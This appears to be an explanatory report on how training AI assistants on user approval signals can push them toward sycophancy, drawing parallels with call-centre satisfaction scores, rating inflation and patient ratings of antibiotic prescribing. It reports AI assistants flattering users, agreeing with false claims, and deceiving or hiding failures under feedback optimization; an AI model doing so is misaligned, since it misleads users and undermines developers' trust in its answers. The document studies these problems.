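# What optimizing AI assistants for user approval does to their honesty

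## What are user approval signals, and how do they train an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Their developers train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks, partly using people's opinions of their answers. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply, or choose between two replies, and the company may use those choices to adjust the model or to decide which version to release. An approval signal is any such sign that a user liked an answer.

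Approval and truth often go together, since people tend to like answers that turn out to be right, but users can also prefer a false answer to a true one. For example, a user who has had a cold for several days starts taking leftover antibiotics on Monday, feels better by Wednesday, and asks an assistant to confirm that the antibiotics are working. Antibiotics act on bacteria, but colds are caused by viruses, and most go away without treatment. The user may well prefer a reply that congratulates them and credits the antibiotics to one that explains that the cold was probably ending anyway.

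### Honesty, accuracy and agreement

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts, whatever the speaker believes. Speakers are honest if they say only what they believe, with as much confidence as they have, and don't hide what the listener needs to know. A doctor who believes antibiotics cure colds, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. A doctor who knows that antibiotics don't cure colds, but only says how nice it is that the patient feels well, is dishonest without saying anything false.

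It is less obvious what a language model "takes to be true". One practical test is to ask it a question neutrally, then ask again while indicating which answer the user hopes for. If the model answers correctly the first time and wrongly the second, ignorance does not explain the error. This pattern is called sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear when the facts do not support the shift.

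Inappropriate agreement is easier to identify from a single reply. It means endorsing a claim, choice or self-assessment that called for correction or qualification. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, because a test that counts all agreement as failure also penalizes a model for confirming true claims. The paper's automated grader labels the validity of the user's claim, rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags only replies that fail to challenge a claim that needs correction. It matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

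Agreeing that the antibiotics helped the cold is inappropriate agreement. If the user had instead said that antibiotics do nothing for a cold and asked whether it made sense to skip them, a plain yes would have been right, and arguing would have been the opposite mistake. Inappropriate agreement can also occur without any shift toward the user. For example, a model that had learned from bad medical sources might credit the antibiotics however the question was phrased.

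### From raw text to a trained assistant

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they run the model over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts each next fragment better. The model learns a lot about colds and antibiotics from medical pages and forum threads, but it doesn't learn to answer questions consistently. It might follow the user's question with another question, as a forum thread would.

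In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of how the company updates ChatGPT. If the examples include patient corrections of medical mistakes, then most of the time the model will probably correct a user who is wrong about antibiotics.

The next signal is preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person preferred. For example, someone reads both replies about the antibiotics and picks one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to compare answers because they find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong. In mathematics,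 developers can check automatically which answer is right and build the pairs from that, but they have no answer key for most of what people ask an assistant.

From many such choices, developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a number predicting how highly people would rate it. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

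If two responses have equal rewards, people are evenly split between them. If A's reward is higher by about 0.4, 60% of people prefer A, and if it is higher by 1, 73% do. A response's truth affects its reward only by affecting which response people choose. If they choose the congratulation for its warmth, it gets the higher reward.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) restates the known best solution to this trade-off, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

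To illustrate the effect of β with invented figures, suppose the fine-tuned model corrects the antibiotics user 80% of the time and congratulates 20% of the time, and that people prefer the congratulation by 60 to 40. The share of congratulations rises to 27% with β at 1, and to about 94% with β at 0.1. The opinions in the data are the same in both cases, and only the optimization pressure differs, meaning how strongly training pushes the model toward high-reward answers and away from its starting behaviour. Real training only approximates this solution, so the figures show the direction of the effect rather than its size.

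User approval is rarely the only reward. OpenAI lists whether users like the answers alongside correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave). It says the relative weights of these rewards shape the model's behaviour, but does not give the weights. Meta has given them for one set of experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added user approval at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

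### Who gives the signals, and what they can see

The opinions come from paid raters, who follow written instructions to compare or score answers, and from users, who react without instructions to answers they asked for themselves. Lambert reports that professional workforces still generate the datasets for the most popular models.

Han and colleagues think this is a weakness, since raters apply priorities that researchers wrote down, which may not match those of everyday users. User feedback also has commercial advantages. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it is free to the company, fits its interest in satisfied customers, and could help tailor answers to each person. But another Meta team, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), kept trained raters as the main source of reward when training chat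 characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They explain in *CharacterFlywheel* that the signals from users remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

User signals fall into three kinds. Explicit signals are opinions that users give on purpose. Implicit signals are things users do with an answer, from which a developer infers an opinion. Engagement signals, such as return visits or session length, measure use of the product as a whole. Strictly speaking, they are not approval, because a person may return often to a product they do not think well of.

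| Signal | Who gives it, and when | What that person can see |
|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison or rating | A rater, during a work shift | The conversation, the answers and the instructions, but not what happens to the person who asked |
| Side-by-side vote | A user, when the product displays two answers | Both answers, before acting on either |
| Thumbs, star or heart | The few users who choose to click, usually just after reading | One answer, and none of the assistant's hidden steps |
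| Copying an answer | A user, within moments | The text, before putting it to use |
| Annoyed follow-up | A user, in the next message | Whatever faults have shown up so far |
| Keeping or undoing an edit | A programmer or writer, minutes or hours later | The edit in place and, with code, whether it runs |
| Continuing or returning | A user, from minutes to weeks later | Everything since, mixed with habit, mood and need |

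Explicit signals are rare. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's assistant received a heart. The hearts were concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to close a conversation warmly. So the reactions available for training come from an unusual set of conversations, and a heart at the end of a chat may express thanks more than a judgement of the last answer.

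Implicit signals are more plentiful. Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, trains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept or reject, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). For Composer, its coding assistant, the company tracks whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the programmer sends a dissatisfied follow-up, and it typically has this feedback within an hour (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Feedback in conversation is harder to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large collections of chat logs for reactions in users' next messages (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*). Training on the content of those reactions, not just whether they were positive, improved results on a test of short questions but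 not on one of longer, more complex questions.

Users' actions do have one advantage over their stated opinions, because politeness doesn't distort them. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a paper on small models that learn from their users, gives the example of a customer who thanks a shopping assistant but gives up without buying anything. Some actions, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, also come late enough to reflect what the user could not see at first. The paper advises trusting a stated opinion only when the user can check the result. The antibiotics user cannot, because they would feel better whether or not the tablets did anything. Hidden steps cause the same difficulty. In a booking task that Williams and colleagues simulated, users saw the assistant's message but not the failed booking attempt behind it.

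### What companies say they may do with feedback

The three companies behind the assistants named above all reserve the right to train on feedback, and users who click a feedback button usually share more data than the rating itself.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on conversations from individuals' accounts unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still use that entire conversation for training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

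According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone with a consumer account clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and may train models on it.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when users who have turned off activity saving submit feedback, it includes the last 24 hours of their chats and any files in them. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google may use it to develop its machine-learning technologies. Google's reviewers also assess whether a sample of responses was inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which a thumbs button cannot do.

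The three policies establish what a company may do with user approval, but not how much that approval matters in training. None of them specifies whether a given click becomes a reward, a test result or an example for a human to look at.

### Learning from a lone thumbs-up

The Bradley–Terry formula applies directly to a side-by-side vote but not to a lone thumbs-up, because the user saw only one reply and there is no second reward to subtract. One solution is to train a reward model to predict the click itself. Han and colleagues trained one on a million examples, after raising the share of replies with hearts to 10%, and counted every reply without a heart as a negative. This rule is crude because users leave nearly all replies without a heart, good or bad.

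Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, does not use a separate reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. Each training example is a single reply labeled desirable or undesirable. KTO calculates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model in training is to give that reply than the starting model was. It then subtracts a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has drifted across its replies in general. Training raises this difference for desirable replies and lowers it for undesirable ones, after passing it through an S-shaped curve.

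The reference point substitutes for the missing second reply. If a model raises the probability of liked replies in some blunt way, the reference point rises too and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what is particular to the replies people liked. Because the curve is flat at its ends, a label that clashes badly with the model's current behaviour has almost no effect. This protects against stray clicks but may also discard a difficult and necessary correction.

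KTO works well with imbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples for one model, gave the rest more weight, and still outperformed direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs. They made most of their single labels by splitting up existing comparisons rather than by collecting clicks from a live product. The experiments show that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but KTO cannot distinguish a thumbs-up for a correct diagnosis from a thumbs-up for a comforting one.

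### Choosing which version to release

Approval can shape an assistant even when it isn't part of the training reward. Companies compare several candidate versions of a model in A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side votes and patterns of use in these tests. Nie and colleagues ran theirs for seven days and measured engagement. If one candidate congratulates the antibiotics user, another corrects them, and the first gets more thumbs-up, a company that follows the test result will release the first. Choosing among a handful of candidates pushes a model toward approval much less than thousands of training steps would, but the choice recurs with every update, and each new version usually builds on the last winner.

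A reward model can stand in for the live test. Han and colleagues used their model that predicts hearts to score ten past versions of Meta's assistant, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received from real users. They propose blocking any release that scores badly, but only alongside separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because hearts mainly capture a positive tone.

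Separate checks matter most when the same signal is used both to train a model and to evaluate it. Jackson and colleagues trained Composer on users' reactions and measured its progress the same way, reporting that users kept 2.28% more edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Kept code has at least had to survive in a working project. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for an update to its GPT-4o model. The update also did well with users in an A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release as too sycophantic. A false answer that users like raises both the reward in training and the score in the test.

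## What do satisfaction scores do to call-centre and service workers?

Companies judged workers by customer approval long before they used it to train software. Suppose a traveller phones an airline for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent's bonus depends on the score the traveller gives after the call. The agent could raise the score by finding a cheap way to move the flight to another date, which improves the service. The agent could also ask for a ten before hanging up, which distorts the survey without improving the service. Or the agent could lie and say that a refund is on its way.

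Each of these can raise the score, and a manager who sees only the score cannot tell them apart. A court case and a large study of online ratings document distorted surveys in detail, and there is some evidence that satisfaction incentives improve service. There is little direct evidence that scores lead call-centre agents to tell customers false things.

### How scores reach an agent's pay

In *Agentville*, Colombino, Castellani and colleagues describe call centres they studied for Xerox, some with 800 to 900 agents on one floor. Agents worked in teams of 10 to 15 under a supervisor. The telephone system recorded their average call length, known as average handle time, and their calls per hour. Quality analysts listened to recordings and scored them on a fixed set of categories. Many call centres also track first-call resolution, the share of callers whose problem the agent solves without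 a second call.

In the centres that the Xerox researchers visited, a random selection of customers also received a satisfaction survey after their calls. Agents did not know which calls would be surveyed, but they knew a bad result would lower their pay, which depended on both quantity and quality. Supervisors reviewed the figures with each agent in weekly coaching sessions. The centres' own contracts with clients set targets for much the same measures, with bonuses for beating them and penalties for missing them, so clients' demands passed more or less directly to agents.

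In *Consumers' Reports*, Fuller and Smith (1991) examined how employers used customer feedback to monitor, evaluate and discipline service workers. They called this "management by customers" and argued that it could complicate authority and create new conflicts at work.

Satisfaction is not always part of the formula, however. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit of the tax agency's telephone service, lists what made up an agent's performance score:

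| Measure | Share of the agent's score |
|---|---|
| Average handle time | 22.5% |
| Keeping to the schedule | 22.5% |
| Process, policy and procedure | 13.5% |
| Checking the caller's identity | 11.25% |
| Communication | 11.25% |
| Behaviour | 10% |
| Complete and accurate answers | 9% |

The agency surveyed callers about their satisfaction, but this list does not include the results. Keeping to the schedule counted two and a half times as much as giving a complete and accurate answer, and it included taking calls until one minute before a break.

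Other research suggests that this emphasis on time is common. Banks and Roodt, in *The efficiency and quality dilemma*, surveyed call-centre managers in more than 44 South African organisations and found that efficiency measures drove how they managed. They also cite focus groups in which agents favoured productivity targets, partly because those targets affected their job security. Robinson and Morley (2006), in *Call centre management*, surveyed and interviewed managers who named customer service as their main responsibility. But the measures these managers used led them to focus on the call itself rather than its outcome for the customer, and hitting the target became a goal in itself.

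When a call-centre agent treats a customer badly, the cause may well be a time target rather than a satisfaction score. Many accounts of "bad metrics" in call centres treat the two as the same, but only satisfaction scores resemble the approval signals that developers use to train AI models.

### Raising the score without improving the service

The crudest way for workers to raise their scores is to ask customers for high marks. In Harvard Business Review's *The dangers of linking pay to customer feedback* (2011), the consultant Rob Markey recalls buying a luxury car from a salesman who circled two questions on the manufacturer's upcoming survey. The salesman explained that he could lose his bonus and his access to the best cars if Markey answered either one with less than a ten. Markey calls such begging common practice at many companies, but offers anecdotes rather than counts. Academic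 research on it is thin. In *Marketer requests for positive post-purchase satisfaction evaluations* (2018), Jones and Taylor noted that the literature had given it very little attention, and they interviewed 11 consumers for their own study.

An earlier experiment suggests that asking customers for good ratings can lower their satisfaction. For *The Effect of Requests for Positive Evaluations on Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2014), Jones, Taylor and Kristy Reynolds asked people to imagine an encounter with a salesperson, who in some versions requested a positive evaluation. Those who imagined the request reported an average satisfaction of 6.82 on a nine-point scale, compared with 7.23 for the others, according to Dawn's *Resist temptation to ask customers for glowing reviews* (2014). The researchers attribute the difference to reactance, the tendency to resist pressure on one's freedom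 to choose.

Begging for a high score may work on real customers. Someone imagining a salesman doesn't feel the awkwardness of facing one, or of knowing that his bonus is at stake. A real customer may enjoy the visit less because of the request but still tick the top box out of sympathy. The recorded score would then rise while satisfaction fell.

A less visible method is to invite only happy customers to answer. The best-documented case involves Meriton, an Australian company that lets serviced apartments. It gave guests' email addresses to the travel site TripAdvisor, which then invited the guests to write reviews. Staff added the letters "MSA" to the addresses of guests who had complained or seemed likely to, so that their invitations bounced. BuzzFeed's *Here's how a hotel giant gamed TripAdvisor reviews* reports evidence before the court that staff altered 14,584 addresses between April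 and December 2015. Meriton also withheld the addresses of everyone who had stayed at a property during a major disruption there.

The Federal Court of Australia found that these practices reduced the number of negative reviews and gave a falsely favourable impression of the apartments. That impression would have been misleading even if every published review had been sincere. The court ordered Meriton to pay A$3 million. The Australian consumer regulator, the ACCC, reports in *Meriton to pay $3 million for misleading consumers on TripAdvisor* that the company's management had directed staff to do it.

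Front-line workers can also influence which customers are surveyed. Markey watched a shop clerk circle the survey invitation on some customers' receipts and not others. He also mentions rumours that branches of the car-hire company Enterprise altered unhappy customers' phone numbers so that interviewers could not reach them. Enterprise treats such practices as grounds for dismissal.

Surveys can also mislead when nobody tampers with them, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. TIGTA (2024), the watchdog for the US tax agency, found that two of the three divisions it examined had not checked their satisfaction surveys for this bias. The third had made limited checks on five of its 13 surveys.

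### Getting rid of difficult callers

If the survey starts at the end of a call, an agent can avoid a bad rating by keeping the caller from reaching it. Grayson writes in *Gaming the Score* that an agent with an upset caller may go out of their way to make the caller hang up first. An agent could also transfer the caller to a colleague, if the survey then counts toward the colleague's score. Grayson works for the polling company Ipsos and gives no data on how often agents do any of this, so this is industry commentary.

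Firmer evidence shows that agents cut calls short, but for other reasons. *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown and colleagues, 2005) examined a year of records from a bank's call centre. From January to October, 7% of calls lasted less than ten seconds. The manager discovered that agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest and took steps to stop it in October. In November and December, the share was 2%. The paper says that agents often hang up on customers when their employer puts too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled.

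Managers can do the same on a larger scale. The Canada Revenue Agency once had a target of answering 80% of calls within two minutes. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found in 2017 that, to reach this target, the agency blocked many calls before they got to an agent or the automated service, so the blocked callers did not count as having waited.

Neither the bank's agents nor the tax agency was protecting a satisfaction score, but satisfaction surveys share a weakness with the agency's waiting-time target, because both leave out people who never received the service. The agency later reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, based on surveys of fewer than 2% of answered calls, which excluded callers who had failed to reach an agent.

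### Ratings that rise on their own

On some platforms, scores lose their meaning because of how people rate. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers for tasks such as programming, graphic design and data entry. The share of jobs rated five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Freelancers might have improved, or employers might have become more lenient, so the researchers looked for other signs of what employers really thought.

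The platform began asking employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars.

The researchers also trained a model on early written reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The predicted scores rose, which suggests the work improved somewhat, but they rose much less than the actual scores. By this estimate, more than half of the increase in actual scores was inflation. Employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

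Employers may have been this generous partly because they feared retaliation, but they also seemed unwilling to damage a freelancer's prospects. After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings. It published them in batches, so freelancers generally couldn't work out who had given which score, and employers had little reason to fear retaliation. Private ratings still began to rise at once, although the tone of the written reviews changed little.

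As low scores become rarer, each one does more harm to the person who receives it, so raters become even less willing to give one. Filippas and colleagues expect less rating inflation where the relationship is less personal, as when customers rate products on Amazon. By that reasoning, ratings of AI assistants should be less inflated than ratings of freelancers, because a thumbs-down puts nobody's livelihood at risk. A user who feels attached to an assistant might still hesitate to give it a low rating.

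### When satisfaction incentives improve service

Satisfaction scores can encourage good service as well as gaming. The agents Colombino and colleagues observed knew that the surest way to avoid a bad survey was to spend as long as it took to solve the customer's problem, even though this lengthened their average call. In a workplace that otherwise rewards speed, a survey that affects pay may be the only incentive to take that time.

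*An empirical investigation of an incentive plan that includes nonfinancial performance measures* (Banker, Potter and Srinivasan, 2000) provides the best-known field evidence. It covers 18 hotels run by a chain that had rewarded its managers mainly for financial results, then began rewarding them on other measures too, including customer satisfaction. Both satisfaction and financial results improved after the change. Satisfaction was more closely associated with long-term financial performance than with immediate results.

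The link to later financial results makes it less likely that the hotels had merely learned to collect better scores, because a guest who gives a higher score as a favour has no particular reason to come back. However, the chain did not introduce the plan at random, so other changes during the same years could account for some of the improvement. The plan also rewarded hotel managers, who can hire staff, change procedures and have rooms repaired. A call-centre agent has far fewer ways to make customers happier, and asking for a ten is one of the easiest ways to raise a score.

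A less rigorous example comes from Enterprise, which measures the percentage of customers who say they were completely satisfied with their rental. According to Markey, low-scoring branches at first criticized the questionnaire and the sampling, but employees came to trust the results after the company refined its methods and learned to prevent gaming. Markey concludes that most companies should eventually link pay to customer feedback. He is candid about the problems, but he is also an advocate who co-wrote a book promoting a customer-feedback score.

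Sometimes the customer gets better service at the company's expense. In one centre that Colombino and colleagues studied, company policy allowed only limited telephone support for customers who had not bought the optional support package. Agents feared that a customer who got limited help would return a negative survey. Breaking the rule by giving full support could also count against them, but a bad survey hurt them far more, so they had good reason to ignore the policy.

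An agent who waives a fee or grants an undeserved refund to protect a rating faces much the same choice. This costs the employer money, but the customer gets the help or the refund. The airline agent's false promise has no immediate downside during the call, but it leaves the customer worse off later. An AI model that only answers questions usually can't give refunds, so it has fewer ways to please a dissatisfied user apart from what it writes.

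### Displaying feelings that one does not have

Service workers also please customers by how they appear to feel. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a book based largely on research among flight attendants at Delta Air Lines. The term means managing one's feelings, as part of a paid job, to produce the display the employer wants. Hochschild distinguished surface acting, in which workers show a feeling they do not have, from deep acting, in which they try to make themselves feel it. An attendant facing a rude passenger might put on a smile (surface acting), or might imagine that the passenger is afraid of flying in order to feel some sympathy (deep acting).

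Hochschild also studied bill collectors, whose employers wanted them to show suspicion and sometimes anger. Pleasing the customer is therefore only one reason for emotional labour, and satisfaction scores did not create it, though they do reward it. Banks and Roodt describe how call-centre managers listen to recordings to judge an agent's tone of voice, enthusiasm and friendliness, so managers can also reward emotional displays directly. In the foreword to Burgess and Connell's *Developments in the Call Centre Industry*, Stephen Deery writes that most centres script conversations tightly and give agents few breaks from the emotional demands of the work. He attributes this mainly to the drive for cheap, standardised service rather than to surveys.

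How dishonest such displays are depends on what they lead the customer to believe. Most callers understand that a cheerful greeting is part of the job. If the airline agent says "I'd be just as upset in your place" without feeling it, the statement is untrue but doesn't mislead the traveller about the ticket. The dishonesty is more serious when warmth replaces information, as when the agent sympathises at length but never mentions that the deadline for changing the flight is tonight. In a survey straight after the call, the traveller would probably reward the sympathy, not yet knowing about the deadline.

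### Whether customers hear the truth

The Canadian audit is unusual because it has figures for both satisfaction and accuracy. Between February and May 2025, auditors phoned the tax agency 167 times and asked general questions whose answers they knew. Agents accurately answered 17% of the questions on individual taxes, 56% of those on benefits and 54% of those on business taxes. Yet 77% of callers said they were satisfied, which suggests that many were satisfied with wrong answers.

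That comparison is misleading because the figures cover different calls. Only about a fifth of the calls that agents answer involve general questions. The rest concern the caller's own account, such as the status of an application. For those calls, the auditors reviewed recordings and found that 93% of answers on individual taxes were accurate. If individual-tax calls have the same mix, the two accuracy figures imply that roughly 78% of answers were right, close to the share of callers who were satisfied.

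The Canada Revenue Agency's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) gives a higher figure. It reports that the agency's quality-monitoring programme reviews more than 100,000 recordings a year and found accurate information 92% of the time. But when the auditors rechecked a sample of these reviews, they found that evaluators had missed errors and omissions. The evaluators had rated every business-tax call in the sample accurate and complete, whereas the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and only half complete. In one case, an evaluator had marked a call as accurate after checking only one answer, although the others were wrong.

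The agency also made little use of what it learned. It spent more than 130,000 hours on these reviews in 2024–25, which led to about 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. That is less than half an hour per agent. The auditors found no sign that anyone had given the misinformed callers the correct information.

None of this shows that satisfaction scores make agents less truthful. The agency did not count satisfaction in its agents' evaluations, and the agents may not have known the answers. They kept the auditors on hold for about a quarter of the conversation time, partly to look things up. A stronger test would match each caller's rating with the accuracy of the answer they received, and compare agents whose pay depends on ratings with agents whose pay does not. Neither the Canadian auditors nor the Xerox researchers made that comparison.

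The audit does show why a satisfaction survey could miss wrong answers. The auditors had looked up the right answers beforehand, but most callers, like the user who took antibiotics for a cold, cannot check what they hear before they rate it.

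## What happens when customers cannot judge the quality of what they rate?

Economists sort goods and services by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge the colour of a coat before paying for it and the quality of a meal after eating it. A credence service is one whose quality the customer cannot judge even after receiving it. Car repair is a common example. If a car runs well after a mechanic replaces a part, the driver usually can't tell whether the old part was faulty.

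Customers can judge some aspects of many services but not others. Patients can tell whether a doctor listened and explained things clearly, but rarely whether the diagnosis was right. When they rate the visit as a whole, they may judge the diagnosis by how well the doctor listened and explained things. Users of AI assistants are in a similar position, since they can test code but rarely a diagnosis.

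In medicine, teaching and vehicle inspection, researchers have compared what clients liked with an independent measure of quality. Much of this evidence shows only that clients give higher ratings to professionals who do what pleases them, not that the ratings change what the professionals do. Doctors who never look at their ratings could still be rated higher for visits that end with a prescription.

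### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) covers one year of video visits at Included Health, a US company. It includes adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection such as a cold, and excludes those who also had a condition that might justify an antibiotic. By the paper's standard, none of these patients needed an antibiotic, but 14.8% got one. Immediately after the visit, the app asked patients to rate the doctor or nurse from one to five stars, and they did so for 47,695 of 68,607 visits.

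| What the patient received | Rated visits | Five stars | One star |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another prescription only | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| No prescription | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% |

The researchers then adjusted for diagnosis, visit length, and various patient and provider characteristics. The odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription, and 1.55 times as high with a non-antibiotic prescription.

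Kambam and colleagues question whether these differences are meaningful, since nearly everyone gave five stars. At these rates, a doctor who never prescribed anything would get about eight ratings in every 100 below five stars, and one who always prescribed antibiotics would get about two. Few patients would notice the difference in an average score, but it could matter a lot to a doctor whose employer bases bonuses on a ranking by these ratings.

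Longer visits improved ratings only slightly, with each extra minute raising the odds of five stars by about 3%. The average visit lasted nine minutes. If that rate held for much longer visits, a doctor would have to add roughly half an hour to make up for withholding an antibiotic. Prescribing a different drug, most often a cough medicine or nasal spray, made up about half the difference in ratings. These drugs can relieve symptoms, but patients rated the visit before they could have taken them, so the higher ratings can't reflect whether the drugs worked.

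Patients also gave higher ratings when they were diagnosed with bronchitis rather than an upper respiratory infection. The researchers suggest that a more serious-sounding diagnosis may have made patients feel that their symptoms were justified. If so, the wording of a diagnosis can please patients much as a prescription does.

The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned antibiotics at random. Patients who received them may have been sicker, or more grateful for other reasons. The study also excluded sinusitis, which sometimes does call for an antibiotic, so it would miss cases where a doctor recorded a cold as sinusitis to justify prescribing one.

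Included Health was also unusual in training its providers when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal. Their antibiotic prescribing rate for upper respiratory infections was almost 75% lower than published rates for telemedicine. In 2018, Martinez and colleagues had found the same link between antibiotics and ratings in a telemedicine service for adults, but with larger odds ratios. Kambam and colleagues think the training may explain why the link was weaker at Included Health, though patients there may also have expected fewer prescriptions.

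Not every study finds a link between antibiotic prescriptions and satisfaction. *Patient and Provider Perspectives on Pediatric Telemedicine During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Katz, Spencer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed parents at a children's practice in Tennessee. After in-person visits, satisfaction averaged about 93 whether or not the child received an antibiotic. But only 5% of parents answered, and only 14 of the visits they rated involved an antibiotic, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The paper suggests that parents may have cared less about the prescription because they already knew the doctor.

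There is stronger evidence that doctors can prescribe less without annoying their patients. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care*, a systematic review, covers trials of programmes meant to cut antibiotic use. In the one trial for which it gives satisfaction figures, 76.3% of patients in the programme were at least very satisfied, compared with 63.2% in the control group. In another trial, however, patients who left without an antibiotic were more likely to return within 30 days if their doctor was in the programme, although only 1.41% did, compared with 0.43% in the control group.

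The evidence on whether ratings cause doctors to prescribe antibiotics is mostly opinion. Kambam and colleagues cite surveys in which providers named fear of a poor rating as one reason for overprescribing. Jeffrey Gerber, who runs a programme to control antibiotic use at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, argued in The Hospitalist's *DTC telemedicine* that prescribing an antibiotic is the best way to get five stars after a video visit. Gerber was therefore not surprised that telemedicine doctors prescribe antibiotics more often than doctors in clinics.

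But video services that sell directly to patients also differ from clinics in many other ways. The doctor usually can't examine the patient and may never see them again. Video alone doesn't seem to be the cause. In 694 US primary care practices, children with respiratory infections received fewer antibiotics when seen by telemedicine, according to epocrates' *Telemedicine tied to lower antibiotic use for kids’ respiratory infections* (2026). Ratings are therefore one possible explanation among several.

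### Satisfaction, spending and deaths

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known warning about patient satisfaction. It used data on 51,946 adults from a US government survey that follows people for two years. In the first year, respondents reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these answers with the care each person used in the second year. They also had death records for 36,428 of the respondents, covering 3.9 years on average.

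In the second year, care for the most satisfied quarter of patients cost 8.8% more than care for the least satisfied quarter, and spending on prescription drugs was 9.1% higher. The most satisfied patients were more likely to be admitted to hospital, though somewhat less likely to visit an emergency department. They also had a 26% higher risk of death. These comparisons adjust for age, income, insurance, chronic disease, self-reported health and the previous year's use of care.

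One explanation is that satisfied patients got more of what they asked for, including drugs and procedures that didn't help them and caused some harm. Another is that seriously ill people depend more on their doctors and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues had some evidence against the second. The most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, and when the researchers excluded people with poor health and several chronic diseases, the difference in mortality grew to 44%.

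The finding on deaths has not held up well as evidence of harmful care. Critics at UCLA point out that health care could have prevented only 21% of the deaths. Even the best care would not save a patient with advanced pancreatic cancer, for example. *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu et al., 2014) reanalysed the same survey and separated preventable deaths from unpreventable ones. Satisfaction predicted only the unpreventable deaths. If pleasing but poor care were killing patients, one would expect nearly the reverse. However, with only about 270 preventable deaths, the analysis could have missed a moderate effect on them.

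The reanalysis also found that more than half of respondents were in a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking a year later. A single survey is therefore a poor measure of how satisfied someone was over the several years in which the deaths occurred.

Several members of the original team returned to the question with more data in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), which covered 92,952 people and counted only deaths within the two years of the survey. When they adjusted for age, income and similar characteristics, satisfaction had no relation to mortality. When they also adjusted for how healthy people said they were, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying than the least satisfied. Also adjusting for smoking, disease and use of care barely changed this figure. The pattern appeared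 only in women.

Oddly, the link appears only after adjusting for self-reported health, and the way people answer surveys may explain why. Optimistic people may rate both their health and their doctor generously. Among people who report good health, the most satisfied might then be sicker than they report. The 2019 paper does not test this idea, but it concludes that the cause may lie in the characteristics of satisfied women rather than in their care.

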